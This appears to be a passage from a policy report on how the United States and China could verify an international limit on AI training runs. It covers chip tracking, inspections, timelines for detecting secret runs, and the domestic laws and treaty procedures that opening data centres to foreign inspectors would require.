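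Scher and Thiergart estimate that engineers could design and test one kind of secure processor, attached to existing chips, in less than two years. They also favour the cruder method of limiting the connections between groups of chips. A group of 128 chips could still be used to answer customers' questions, which requires little communication between groups, but could not be used efficiently with thousands of other chips to train a model. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a way to record all the data entering and leaving a cluster, though someone would still have to interpret the records.

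Inspectors need little new technology. They would count a site's chips, put up cameras, and return to check that no chips had been removed. Tracking new chips from the factory is easier than finding old ones because few companies make new chips. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all advanced logic chips, and only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026, *How to Catch a GPU*).

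Intelligence agencies would look for undeclared data centres. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on a small building. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a satellite-image search program that found every data centre in its sample above that size and missed every one below it. At 1,000 chips the cooling resembles a hospital's, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container. They warn that the 10-megawatt threshold rests on a single study, and that a state deliberately hiding a site might conceal even 100,000 chips, though with difficulty. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owner. Further tracing might still leave about a million unaccounted for.

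Large projects also employ many people who might report violations. OpenAI credited 287 people with work on GPT-4, and Google DeepMind credited 1,254 with work on Gemini. An agency could interview such staff, reward them for reporting violations or give them regular private contact with inspectors. These methods need little new technology, but nobody knows how well they would work against a state that picks a few loyal people and watches them closely. As AI takes over more of the research, fewer people will know enough to report a violation.

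*Verifying International Agreements on AI* leaves open which organisations should run the checks, so the table suggests American offices based on what they already do.

| Method | Staff | Likely American office | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip security features | Hardware security engineers | National Security Agency, Energy Department laboratories | Present in some chips, but probably too easy to break |
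| Separate devices | Sensor technicians, machine learning engineers | Defense Threat Reduction Agency on site; CAISI or the laboratories for analysis | One type within two years, others later |
| Inspections | Inspectors, data centre technicians, interpreters | Defense Threat Reduction Agency | At once, if the host agrees |
| Intelligence collection | Image analysts, cyber specialists, case officers | CIA, National Security Agency, satellite agencies | Available now, but weak against small sites |
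| Interviews and whistleblowers | Interviewers, lawyers, interpreters | Defense Threat Reduction Agency, Justice Department | Soon, with unknown effectiveness |

### A training run of 29 days

Suppose the United States and China agree to declare any training run above 10²⁶ operations. Four of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would ban runs above limits between 10²⁴ and 10²⁷. A company with 100,000 chips, each doing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second (about what an H100 achieves in training), can do 4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second. It would reach 10²⁶ in 2.5 million seconds, or 29 days. With chips two and a half times as fast, it would take less than 12 days.

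If the company is honest, the agencies have little urgent work. The company must declare the run to its own government before it starts, the government notifies the other side, and analysts later rerun samples of the job. If companies had to declare a run only once it passed 10²⁶, the rival would learn of the model after it already existed.

Now suppose a Chinese company declares that the cluster is answering customers' questions, but secretly trains a model on it. An optimistic American timetable might look like this:

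| Day | Step | American office | What could delay it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | Check: sensor readings stop matching the declared work | CAISI or laboratory analysts | No sensors, or readings that arrive monthly |
| 5 | Query to Beijing | State Department notification centre | No agreement on what justifies a query |
| 6–10 | Beijing replies | State Department, with technical advisers | A vague answer, or a plausible innocent one |
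| 11–16 | Inspectors visit and analysts rerun samples | Defense Threat Reduction Agency, laboratories | No right of entry, or no trusted cluster |
| 17–21 | Finding | State Department, with the intelligence agencies | Disputes over evidence or wording |
| 22–25 | Response | President and National Security Council | No prepared options |

Finding a violation is the step most likely to take longer than this timetable allows. Messages and inspectors can travel quickly if the agreement allows it, and a president can decide in hours. But Washington took about six years to publish its finding that Russia's missile violated the INF Treaty. Negotiators could make a violation easier to establish by defining a refusal to admit inspectors as a violation in itself. Officials would then only have to show that the host had kept inspectors out.

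The agreement could also let one side stop the run while both argue about it. For ambiguous evidence, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists steps of increasing severity, from a request for clarification through closer investigation to a temporary pause of the cluster and partial penalties. If the pause took effect with the query on day 5, the company would have completed only about a sixth of the run. With the faster chips, which finish before day 12, an early pause might be the only way to act in time. But false alarms would be expensive, since 100,000 idle chips cost $4.8 million a day at an assumed $2 per chip-hour. A government could also send queries merely to slow its rival down.

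A cheat might instead use fewer chips in a hidden site and accept a slower run. With the same speed per chip, the sums are as follows:

| Hidden chips | Power | Time to reach 10²⁶ | Time to reach 10²⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 megawatts | 29 days | 7 hours |
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | 289 days | 3 days |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | 8 years | 29 days |

At a threshold of 10²⁶, satellites offer fair protection, because a single site too small for them to recognise would need more than nine months to reach it. At 10²⁴, the limit in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, 1,000 chips in an ordinary-looking building could reach the threshold in a month. As algorithms improve, developers can get the same abilities from less compute, which will push governments towards lower thresholds. Scher and Thiergart add that sites with perhaps 5,000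 chips each might train one model together, so the 100,000 chips in the first row need not all be in one building.

The agency would also have to account carefully for the computing done in known data centres. If a country has a million chips and the agency can explain 90 per cent of their work, the other 10 per cent is enough for a training run of 10²⁶ operations every 29 days.

A government may still have time to respond after a secret training run finishes, because one new model does not necessarily give a rival a decisive lead. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause in AI development during which computing power keeps doubling every six months. A country that starts six months behind would need 12 months to catch up if it secretly resumed work at the start of the pause, but less than six months if it did so two years later. Deterring cheating takes more monitoring as the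 time to respond shrinks. In the model, the necessary monitoring becomes too expensive to justify the agreement after about 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring would extend that to about 32 months, while doubling it would rule out an agreement from the start. These figures are only illustrative because they depend on an invented scenario and assumed payoffs. But if computing power keeps growing during a pause, the agencies will have to work faster each year.

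### How much can a government let its rival see?

Gan considers the financial cost of monitoring but does not account for the secrets it reveals. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, think the risk of revealing secrets is the main obstacle to arms control. They argue that fear of cheating alone cannot explain why states so seldom limit their weapons, because a state could prove its compliance by opening everything to inspection. States refuse because inspectors looking for banned weapons may also learn how to defeat the permitted ones.

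Their model puts a floor and a ceiling on monitoring. The floor is the least that will deter cheating. Let λ be the chance that a secret programme succeeds in a given period, k its cost, G the gain from success, S what the cheat loses if the agreement collapses, and τ the chance that monitors catch an unfinished programme. Leaving aside the discount on future gains, cheating does not pay if

[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ λG − k

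The left side is the expected loss from the agreement ending. It ends if the programme succeeds, because everyone then notices, or if monitors catch the programme first. With G = 10, S = 3 and k = 0.5, monitors need at least a 38 per cent chance of catching a programme that has a 20 per cent chance of success in each period. If the chance of success rises to 30 per cent, they need at least a 76 per cent chance of catching it.

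The ceiling is the most access a host can allow before its rival learns enough that it would rather attack or rearm than keep the agreement. If the floor is above the ceiling, the two sides cannot make a deal.

Coe and Vaynman find this problem in different periods. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships, which took years to build and were easy for spies to see. They did not limit aircraft or armies, partly because Britain feared inspectors would discover how poorly it had prepared for war. In the 1990s, even after Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes, it obstructed visits to the security office that had hidden them. The same office protected Saddam Hussein, whom the United States was trying to overthrow. For the INF Treaty, the United States first proposed inspections "anytime anywhere", then concluded it could not accept them at its own plants.

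AI probably increases the minimum amount of inspection needed, because a secret training run can succeed within weeks and the gain might be large. How much inspection a state can accept depends on what the inspectors want to see. Counting chips reveals the location and size of a country's data centres, which is similar to what Washington and Moscow told each other about their nuclear bases. Checking what the chips do could expose algorithms and weights, and anyone who copies the weights has the model. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that such a theft could erase years of technological advantage. The risk is greater in a data centre that also works for an army or an intelligence agency.

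INF negotiators eased the problem with a factory sensor that did not reveal the technical details of permitted missiles. The AI equivalent would be a device that reports only whether a computing job obeyed the rules. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests that such devices could work even in military data centres with no outside connection, with only brief statements of compliance leaving the site. The devices would reveal nothing about data centres without them. An international body could do the checks instead, but both governments would have to trust it, and the CIA penetrated the international inspection teams in Iraq.

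The verification methods that governments could use soonest are among those that reveal the most to a rival. Inspectors and interviewers could start within months, but they might learn more than they need to. Devices that would limit what a rival learns still need years of work.

### Can inspectors recognise forbidden research?

Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, doubt that arms control can work for military AI. They examined 24 weapons technologies and asked how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses, and how widely armies and companies use each technology. Where the uses look alike and the technology is widely used, as with drones and cyber weapons, governments have made almost no agreements. A military AI system and a civilian one may differ only in their code, and inspecting that code could reveal much about a country's other weapons and products. Vaynman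 and Volpe therefore place AI in what they call the "dead zone" for arms control, and expect it to stay there even when governments understand its uses better.

Their argument applies best to rules about purpose, such as a ban on certain military models. A limit on compute covers every large training run, so inspectors don't need to know what the model is for. Coe and Vaynman mention a similar option for the interwar powers, which could have banned all motor vehicles, including civilian ones, to make limits on mechanised armies easier to check. That would have sacrificed the economic value of vehicles. A cap on the largest training runs would sacrifice much less, but the loss would grow each time governments lowered the threshold.

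Rules on research are harder to check. Research into safer training methods may use the same code and chips as research into more powerful ones, and each experiment may be far below the compute threshold. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) notes that testing ideas takes compute, that few people can advance the frontier, and that AI will probably automate much of the work. A verifying authority could therefore watch both the compute and the experts. Automation would leave it fewer people to interview but more records on monitored chips. Even so, inspectors would often have to judge what an experiment was for, and the two governments could disagree in good faith.

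*Verifying International Agreements on AI* acknowledges that no compute limit can work forever while chips and algorithms improve. Verification could still keep the most capable models under observation while governments prepare defences against the abilities that will later spread.

### Years and money

Many of the verification tools exist only as designs or early prototypes. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that international proposals depend on mechanisms that do not exist at the standard governments would need, including meters built into chips and cryptographic proof that a training run followed the rules.

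Private funders granted $4.1 million in 2024 for research on secure processors attached to AI chips. They expected to give another $2 to $10 million in 2025 for hardware-based methods, some of it for purposes other than checking agreements. By comparison, the On-Site Inspection Agency's planned budget was more than $120 million a year. The equipment might be affordable once it is designed. Sensors for all 20.2 million chips in Epoch AI's count would cost about $2 billion at an assumed $100 each, while the chips would cost about $600 billion at $30,000 each.

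Some existing government work is relevant to verification. In a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, the UK AI Security Institute used confidential computing to run safety tests without exposing confidential information. The partners were willing, so the pilot provides little evidence about whether the technology would withstand a hostile state. The US Defense Department's Trusted Foundry Program, which approves secure chip suppliers, might provide monitoring devices that the United States trusts. China would want its own supplier or the right to examine every design.

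*Verifying International Agreements on AI* recommends building and piloting verification tools, then inviting the best attackers to break them, before manufacturing them in quantity. Intelligence agencies employ some of those attackers. But an agency that found a flaw might keep it secret and exploit it, so each government would need to run its own tests.

### Incident channels and shared tests

An incident channel requires almost none of this. It needs a staffed office and companies that report to it, but nobody has to enter a data centre or handle a rival's weights. Fujimoto and Benz think it may be too early for AI arms control and suggest confidence-building measures, which reduce risk through openness without setting limits. Vaynman and Volpe similarly propose managing how states use AI when it isn't possible to limit what they have, although governments could then respond only after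 harm had occurred.

Shared tests need more technical staff than comparing methods, which a few CAISI employees and their Chinese counterparts could do in a meeting room. To rely on each other's results, the two governments could use Confidential Computing, which can run one country's test on the other's model without exposing the weights or the questions. It can also confirm that the tested weights match those in use. Scher and Thiergart expect basic versions soon but doubt that existing chips could resist an attack by a well-resourced state. The two governments could reduce the risk by starting with older models that neither would much mind losing.

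Engineers who ran such tests would gain some of the skills needed to verify a training limit, but they would still have no legal right to enter a private data centre.

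## How can a government bind its own companies and open them to a rival's inspectors?

Washington and Moscow owned the missile bases that they opened to each other's inspectors, but private companies own the frontier AI models and most of the chips and data centres behind them. If President Trump promised China a cap on training runs, an American company that exceeded the cap might not be breaking any American law, but the United States would still have broken its promise.

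Congress has passed laws opening private chemical plants and nuclear sites to international inspectors. Washington refused to do the same for its biotechnology industry.

### Opening private chemical plants

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in January 1993, bans chemical weapons and sends international inspectors to civilian plants. It covers private industry because many chemicals used in weapons also have civilian uses. For example, manufacturers make plastics with phosgene, a poison gas used in the First World War. The convention sorts chemicals into three schedules, from nerve agents with almost no civilian use (Schedule 1) to chemicals like phosgene that industry makes in bulk (Schedule 3).

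The convention entered into force in April 1997, but Congress did not pass the *Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998* until October 1998. The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the Commerce Department, issued the first rules for companies on 30 December 1999, and inspectors reached American commercial plants in May 2000. Until then, the United States was not meeting its obligation to declare its chemical industry, while inspectors were already visiting plants in other countries.

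The act makes the State Department the national authority that deals with the inspectors' organisation in The Hague. The Commerce Department handles most of the dealings with industry. It writes the rules, collects companies' declarations, obtains warrants and helps some facilities prepare, under powers described in its *Chemical Weapons Convention regulations*. Its officials also escort the inspectors. An FBI agent must accompany every team, but the act bars staff of the federal environmental and workplace safety agencies from doing so, so that companies need not fear a treaty visit will lead to a fine for an unrelated violation.

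When the organisation announces a routine inspection, the State Department must notify the plant within six hours, or as soon as possible after that. It then needs the owner's consent or a warrant for the inspection to go ahead. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects businesses as well as homes from unreasonable searches, and a treaty cannot remove that protection. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Supreme Court ruled that federal safety inspectors needed a warrant to enter an Idaho contractor's premises without the owner's consent. Congress therefore let chemical companies withhold consent "for any reason or no reason".

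If a company refuses a routine visit, the government asks a judge for an administrative warrant. It must show that the plant is subject to inspection and that the organisation chose it by the convention's procedures, which for Schedule 3 plants means a weighted random draw. The government does not have to suspect the company of wrongdoing. The judge must decide promptly and normally hears only the government's side.

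A country can request a challenge inspection when it suspects another of cheating. If the owner refuses, the government must meet a higher standard and get a criminal search warrant, which requires probable cause to believe that somebody has broken the law. The judge sees the evidence or reasons that the accusing country supplied. No country requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years, so this procedure remained untested.

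Once a judge has issued a warrant, the U.S. Code makes it unlawful to keep the inspectors out or obstruct them. The penalty is up to $25,000 for each day of obstruction, and anyone who obstructs knowingly can go to prison for up to a year.

### Protecting companies' secrets

The 1998 act provides for managed access through facility agreements, which list the areas, computers and records that inspectors may and may not examine. A plant's owner can help prepare the agreement and, where possible, watch the government negotiate it. Inspectors may not see pricing, personnel or research data unless the convention requires it. The owner decides who takes a chemical sample.

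A company that loses a trade secret can sue the US government for compensation. The company must first produce enough evidence to suggest that an inspector took the secret, and the government then has to disprove the claim. The government must then try to recover the money abroad. It must also impose sanctions for at least ten years on an inspector whose actions made it liable, and for at least five years on a foreign government that knowingly encouraged the theft. These sanctions would deter China less than most countries because the US has barred arms sales to it since 1989.

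Congress also added exceptions that weakened the inspections:

- The president may refuse any inspection that might threaten national security.
- No sample may leave the United States for analysis.
- Companies need not report or open plants for mixtures containing less than 10 per cent of a Schedule 2 chemical or 80 per cent of a Schedule 3 chemical.

The presidential veto does the most damage, because the convention gives a country no right to refuse a challenge inspection. The host can already shroud equipment and restrict access to protect unrelated secrets. Any other member could pass the same law. If China's legislature gave Xi Jinping a veto over visits to Chinese data centres, American officials would probably conclude that they could not verify China's compliance with an AI agreement.

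Some exemption for small activities is reasonable, and an AI law would need one too. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes overseeing only projects that use thousands of advanced chips for months, which would exempt most companies. But with any threshold, a cheat would know how much it can do without reporting.

The act also bars the government from getting a warrant for a routine visit to a Schedule 3 plant or a maker of certain other organic chemicals if the visit would take the national total above 20 in a year. That pace would be too slow for AI. If a country had 400 declared data centres and inspectors visited 20 of them at random each year, each site would have a 5 per cent chance of a visit in a year and about a 0.4 per cent chance in a given month. A training run could easily start and finish between visits. Inspectors would need sensors that run continuously, or a quick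 way to demand a visit when they suspect something.

### Ten years for the nuclear protocol

The United States took even longer to open its nuclear industry. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) found that Iraq had hidden much of its nuclear programme. The agency then drew up the Additional Protocol, under which countries declare more of their nuclear activities and let inspectors visit more places.

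As a recognised nuclear weapons state, the United States did not have to accept inspections. It volunteered, partly to show countries such as Germany and Japan that their nuclear companies would not be at a commercial disadvantage. It signed its protocol in June 1998, the Senate approved it in 2004, Congress passed the implementing law in December 2006, and the protocol entered into force in January 2009. Like the chemical weapons law, the implementing law requires companies to file reports and requires a warrant if an owner refuses entry.

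The protocol's national security exclusion lets the United States keep the IAEA away from any activity of direct national security significance, and from related places and information. The United States decides what qualifies. The exclusion did little harm because nobody was trying to verify that the United States had no nuclear weapons. In an AI agreement, the same clause could exempt the sites that matter most. American and Chinese companies may train commercial models in data centres that also serve an army or intelligence agency, and either government could describe a frontier model as a matter of national security. Negotiators would have to narrow the exclusion, for instance by letting a host hide what a military cluster is computing but not how many chips it contains.

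China signed an Additional Protocol in December 1998 and brought it into force in March 2002, almost seven years before the United States brought its own into force. China's protocol required less of its industry, since it mainly covered nuclear cooperation with countries that have no nuclear weapons.

### Why Washington rejected the biological weapons protocol

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspection system. Governments spent more than six years negotiating a protocol that would have required declarations from certain laboratories and factories, routine visits to some of them and investigations of suspected violations. In July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, told the other delegations in Geneva that the United States could not support the text, even if it were redrafted.

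The Bush administration argued that the protocol would do little to catch cheats. A weapons programme can fit into a small laboratory and use the same equipment as a vaccine maker, and its staff can clean up before visitors arrive. The administration also feared that visits would expose companies' trade secrets and American research on defences against germ weapons.

The drug industry had opposed routine visits for years. Its trade association, the Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America, would accept investigations of specific suspicions but not visits to companies that nobody suspected. A drug company may depend on a particular microbe or production process that took years to develop, and a visitor might learn a great deal from a few cells or a look at the equipment. Chemical manufacturers, by contrast, had helped negotiate the Chemical Weapons Convention and lobbied the Senate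 to approve it. They stood to lose exports if the United States stayed out, because the convention restricts trade with countries that have not joined.

The drug companies' opposition gave further support to US officials who had their own reasons to dislike inspections, so it is hard to say how much the companies' opposition mattered. In September 2001 The New York Times revealed that the government had been running secret biodefence projects, including one to build and test a model of a Soviet germ bomb.

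AI companies have more in common with drug companies than with chemical manufacturers. A model's weights, like a valuable microbe, are easy to copy and hard to recover, and legitimate research looks much like forbidden research. But large training runs need far more equipment than a germ weapons laboratory, so the administration's argument that inspections would find nothing is weaker for AI. AI companies also lack the chemical industry's trade incentive, but a government could create one by making access to foreign markets or advanced chips depend on joining the agreement.

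### What binds American AI companies now

Most federal arrangements with AI companies are voluntary, including the executive order of June 2026 and the Commerce Department's testing agreements. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed theirs in May, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

On 29 September Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of checks that each company promised to establish. The company monitors its models during training and use, and an internal team makes sure that the monitoring works. An outside auditor assesses both, and an independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure that problems are fixed. The accord created no new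 regulation, although it allows that a law might eventually be sensible. Trump called the accord morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves.

The accord originally had no deadlines, but in early December the companies agreed to some at a meeting with the administration's AI task force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. By 31 December, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of its board committee. But Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

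The accord could still help with a later agreement, because by February each signatory should have people who know how its controls work and an outside auditor who has begun to examine them. But each company hires its own auditor, so China would have little reason to trust the result. The six signatories are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, now listed under SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon, which own many of the data centres an inspector would want to visit, have not signed.

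State governments have gone further than Washington. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to register by 1 January 2027 and report safety incidents within 72 hours. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) puts the fines at up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A similar law in Illinois takes effect in 2027.

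The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) recommends starting with compulsory transparency because AI changes too fast for detailed rules. Transparency may be the right starting point for domestic safety, but a limit on training also requires somebody to enter data centres and stop runs. California does not require developers to undergo audits or meet a safety standard before releasing a model (Moses, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, 2026). In September Governor Gavin Newsom asked state agencies for recommendations on compulsory independent verification, auditors inside companies and emergency shutdown.

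State laws could supply some of the information the US-China incident channel needs, since they require companies to report incidents. But those reports go to state offices, so a federal official would have to obtain them before warning Beijing. The Constitution also bars states from making agreements with foreign powers without Congress's consent, so California could not agree on its own to open its data centres to Chinese inspectors.

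Congress had passed no comprehensive AI law by September 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026). The three states anticipated one and will accept compliance with equivalent federal standards in place of some of their own. Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) describes a bill Senate negotiators were drafting that would let the federal government block unsafe models and override state AI laws. The talks had stalled by the end of the month, according to Everett and Gold's *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026). Belmore's *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (2026) reports that a Republican senator also blocked a separate safety bill from Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat.

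A US president can demand some information without a new law. In 2023 Joe Biden issued an order under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on industry and national defence, that required companies to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations. Donald Trump revoked it on his first day back in office, in January 2025.

### What an AI inspection law would need

The table compares the powers Congress created for chemical plants with the position of American AI companies in December 2026.

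| Power | Chemical plants under the 1998 act | AI companies |
|---|---|---|
| Require reports | Production, use and trade of listed chemicals | Incidents and safety frameworks, under state law; no general federal duty to declare chips or training runs |
| Enter a site | By consent or warrant | By the company's invitation |
| Shield secrets | Facility agreements | Private contracts |
| Punish a refusal to admit inspectors | Up to $25,000 a day and a year in prison | No penalty |
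| Stop a forbidden activity | Court orders and criminal law | No general power to stop a training run |

Congress could copy much of the chemical law, but the fines would have to be far larger. The law's $25,000 daily penalty is about half a per cent of the $4.8 million a day that a cluster of 100,000 chips might cost. Even New York's maximum fine is less than one day's cost. The power to cut off the cluster or hold executives personally liable would be a stronger deterrent.

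A judge can quickly approve a routine warrant based on an affidavit. A warrant for a visit prompted by suspicion would be harder to get. If Congress kept the rule for challenge inspections, the government would have to show probable cause that a crime had been committed, so the law would have to make exceeding the training limit a crime. Some of the evidence might come from Beijing. An American judge would then have to decide whether to believe a Chinese intelligence report, and China might prefer not to submit one if it would reveal a spy or a hacked computer.

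Negotiators could avoid part of this problem by agreeing on objective triggers. If a sensor stopped working or its readings differed from the company's declaration by a set amount, the inspectors could visit under an administrative warrant, without accusing anyone. Courts would have to accept the arrangement, and companies would probably challenge it. In 1998, Congress expected such lawsuits and told courts to give them priority for the first few years.

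Somebody would also have to pay for mistakes. Under the chemical law's approach, taxpayers would compensate a company whose secrets an inspector took. The weights of a frontier model might be worth many billions of dollars, so Congress might want to cap the government's liability, which companies would resist. The question of who pays also arises if the government orders a company to pause a run because of a suspicion that turns out to be false. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* also warns that verification could concentrate power, and suggests requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. That would protect companies from an official acting alone, though it could delay a pause that has to take effect within days.

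Congress could pass a law before an agreement exists, and there is a good argument for starting early. The Commerce Department issued its rules 32 months after the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect. In Gan's model of a pause in AI development, the agreement would no longer be worthwhile after about 19 months.

### Export rules and foreign inspectors

Even a willing company might break the law by showing its technology to a Chinese inspector. Under American export rules, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national counts as an export to that person's country, even if it happens inside the United States. This is called a "deemed export". A conversation can count as a release, and so can a visual inspection that reveals the technology.

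An inspector who only counted chips would probably learn nothing that the rules control. An inspector who studied a chip's design for hidden functions, or read the code for a training run, might well learn controlled information, and the company would then need a licence. The Commerce Department is unlikely to grant one for a Chinese official in normal circumstances, since it restricts China's access to advanced AI chips and the technology to make them. The department went further in 2026 when, according to Asia Society, it ordered that foreign nationals be barred from using Anthropic's Fable 5. Under an order like that, a foreign inspector could not even run a safety test on the model.

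The export regulations already contain exceptions for official inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention and for the IAEA. The Commerce Department could add one for AI inspectors without Congress, limited to the equipment and information that the agreement lets them see. It could issue the exception quickly, but a later administration could withdraw it just as quickly.

The rules also affect how negotiators design inspections. If sensors or a trusted cluster did the sensitive analysis and gave the inspectors only a yes or no answer, the company would export very little technology. Inspectors who had to read the code themselves would need a much broader exception, which would be harder to defend to Congress.

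### Outside evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

Two companies have begun letting outsiders see more of their work. In October 2026 Anthropic announced, in *An update on independent evaluators*, that it had given six staff of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, access similar to an employee's. Anthropic compared them to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. It can require narrow redactions to their reports but cannot veto them. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November, describes agreements with METR and three other organisations. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

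These arrangements give companies practice in deciding what an outsider needs to see and how to protect everything else, decisions that a facility agreement would also require. They also weaken the argument that no company could admit outsiders without ruinous leaks, although a few months of experience with friendly evaluators is limited evidence.

Bank examiners have a legal right to inspect banks, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI chose their evaluators and agreed the terms with them. The companies can also sue an evaluator who breaks a confidentiality agreement, but a foreign government's inspector would normally have immunity from lawsuits and might have orders to steal what he could. Chinese officials would probably not accept a METR report as proof of compliance, since METR is American and the company being checked can edit what METR publishes.

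### China's power over its companies

The Chinese government can make demands of companies more easily than the US government can. It does not have to persuade an independent judge before it enters a data centre, and its cabinet, the State Council, can issue binding regulations without a vote in the legislature. China adopted regulations on controlled chemicals in December 1995, 16 months before the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect, while the United States passed its law 18 months after the convention took effect.

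China's 2023 rules on generative AI require companies to cooperate with official inspections and explain their training data and algorithms when asked. But the rules apply to services for the public in China and exempt models that a company develops and keeps to itself. A limit on training would therefore need a new regulation. The industry ministry would be a natural choice to enforce it, since Asia Society credits the ministry with influence over computing infrastructure and hardware standards.

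Chinese companies do not always do what Beijing wants. China set up a National Data Administration in 2023, partly to loosen large technology companies' hold on their data. Asia Society reports that the companies resisted early attempts to list their data because it was commercially valuable. Companies might also resist a request to list every AI chip, particularly if they had obtained chips in breach of American export controls. Beijing would have to promise them that the list would not lead to American sanctions, and only Washington could guarantee that.

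Foreign inspectors in China would face greater legal obstacles than Chinese inspectors. The Data Security Law of 2021 forbids companies from giving data stored in China to foreign judicial or law enforcement bodies without official approval, and places the strictest controls on data that matter to national security. The law on state secrets, revised in 2024, could cover a data centre that does military work. The Counter-Espionage Law, revised in 2023, extends to documents and data "related to national security and interests", a phrase broad enough to include a training log.

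Beijing could approve exceptions to all of these laws, and it already admits international inspectors to its chemical plants. But an engineer might reasonably fear that telling an American inspector about a hidden cluster would count as espionage, whatever the agreement's terms. Interviews and whistleblower programmes would achieve little in China unless the government published a clear exemption for people who speak to inspectors, and engineers trusted the security services to respect it.

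American officials would also find it harder to learn what Chinese companies had been told to do. Chinese officials could read the American implementing law, follow the court cases and see which companies had refused to admit inspectors. Chinese regulators can give instructions privately, so they might order a company to comply and also tell it to hide things from the inspectors. American negotiators would have good reason to ask for published regulations and a named agency that inspectors could call when a company turned them away.

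## What approval does an agreement need, and how have leaders won it?

An inspection law would give Washington power over its own companies, but the president would also need authority to make the agreement with China. A president can promise, without anyone else's approval, to warn Beijing about AI incidents, but a binding cap on training runs might need the votes of 67 senators.

### Four routes in Washington

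| Route | Approval needed | Legally binding | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty | Two thirds of the senators present | Yes | New START, 2010 |
| Executive agreement backed by Congress | A majority in each house, before or after signing | Yes | SALT I Interim Agreement, 1972 |
| Executive agreement on the president's own authority | None | Yes | Agreement with Italy on protecting classified information |
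| Political commitment | None | No | Multilateral understanding on responsible military use of AI |

If all 100 senators vote, a treaty needs 67 votes. A bill needs only a simple majority in each house, but it usually takes 60 votes in the Senate to end debate. Approving an agreement by bill is therefore a little easier in the Senate, but it also requires a vote in the House of Representatives. The House would probably have to vote on an AI agreement anyway, because inspectors could not enter private data centres without the owners' consent unless Congress passed a new law. One bill could both approve the agreement and create the inspection powers.

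Congress can also give its approval in advance. The Congressional Research Service (2023) cites the CLOUD Act, which authorises data-sharing agreements only with countries that offer strong protections for privacy and civil liberties. Congress could similarly authorise AI agreements that met certain conditions, such as equal access to both countries' data centres. According to a 1996 Justice Department opinion, Congress could let a president substantially change American obligations under an existing arms control treaty.

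It is less clear how far a president can go alone. The Supreme Court has accepted that presidents may settle some financial claims with foreign governments without Congress, but it has said little about other subjects. The Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments* (2026) lists agreements, including a security agreement with Ukraine, for which the State Department relied only on the president's constitutional powers.

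Senators sometimes resist the president's choice of how to approve an agreement. In the debate reproduced in Vote Smart's *Moscow Treaty*, a senator recalled that George W. Bush's administration did not want to make its 2002 nuclear agreement with Russia a treaty. Senator Jesse Helms, a Republican and fierce critic of arms control, led the Senate in insisting on a vote, and Bush gave way.

### Does a training cap limit armaments?

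The 1961 law that created the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency also restricted what a president could agree to alone. The rule is still in force, in the U.S. Code's *Foreign Relations and Intercourse* title. Under it, no action under any act of Congress may oblige the United States to limit its armed forces or armaments "in a militarily significant manner" unless the president makes a treaty or Congress passes a law authorising it. Congress added the quoted phrase in 1994, so minor limits no longer need this approval.

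A senator who wanted a vote on a training cap could argue that the cap would stop the armed forces from training or buying the most capable models. The rule covers limits on the armed forces as well as on armaments, so the senator would not have to prove that a model is a weapon. The U.S. Code's *Arms Control and Disarmament* chapter also defines arms control to include "armaments of all kinds". Trump's executive order of June 2026 would help the senator's case, because it singles out models by their ability to attack critical infrastructure.

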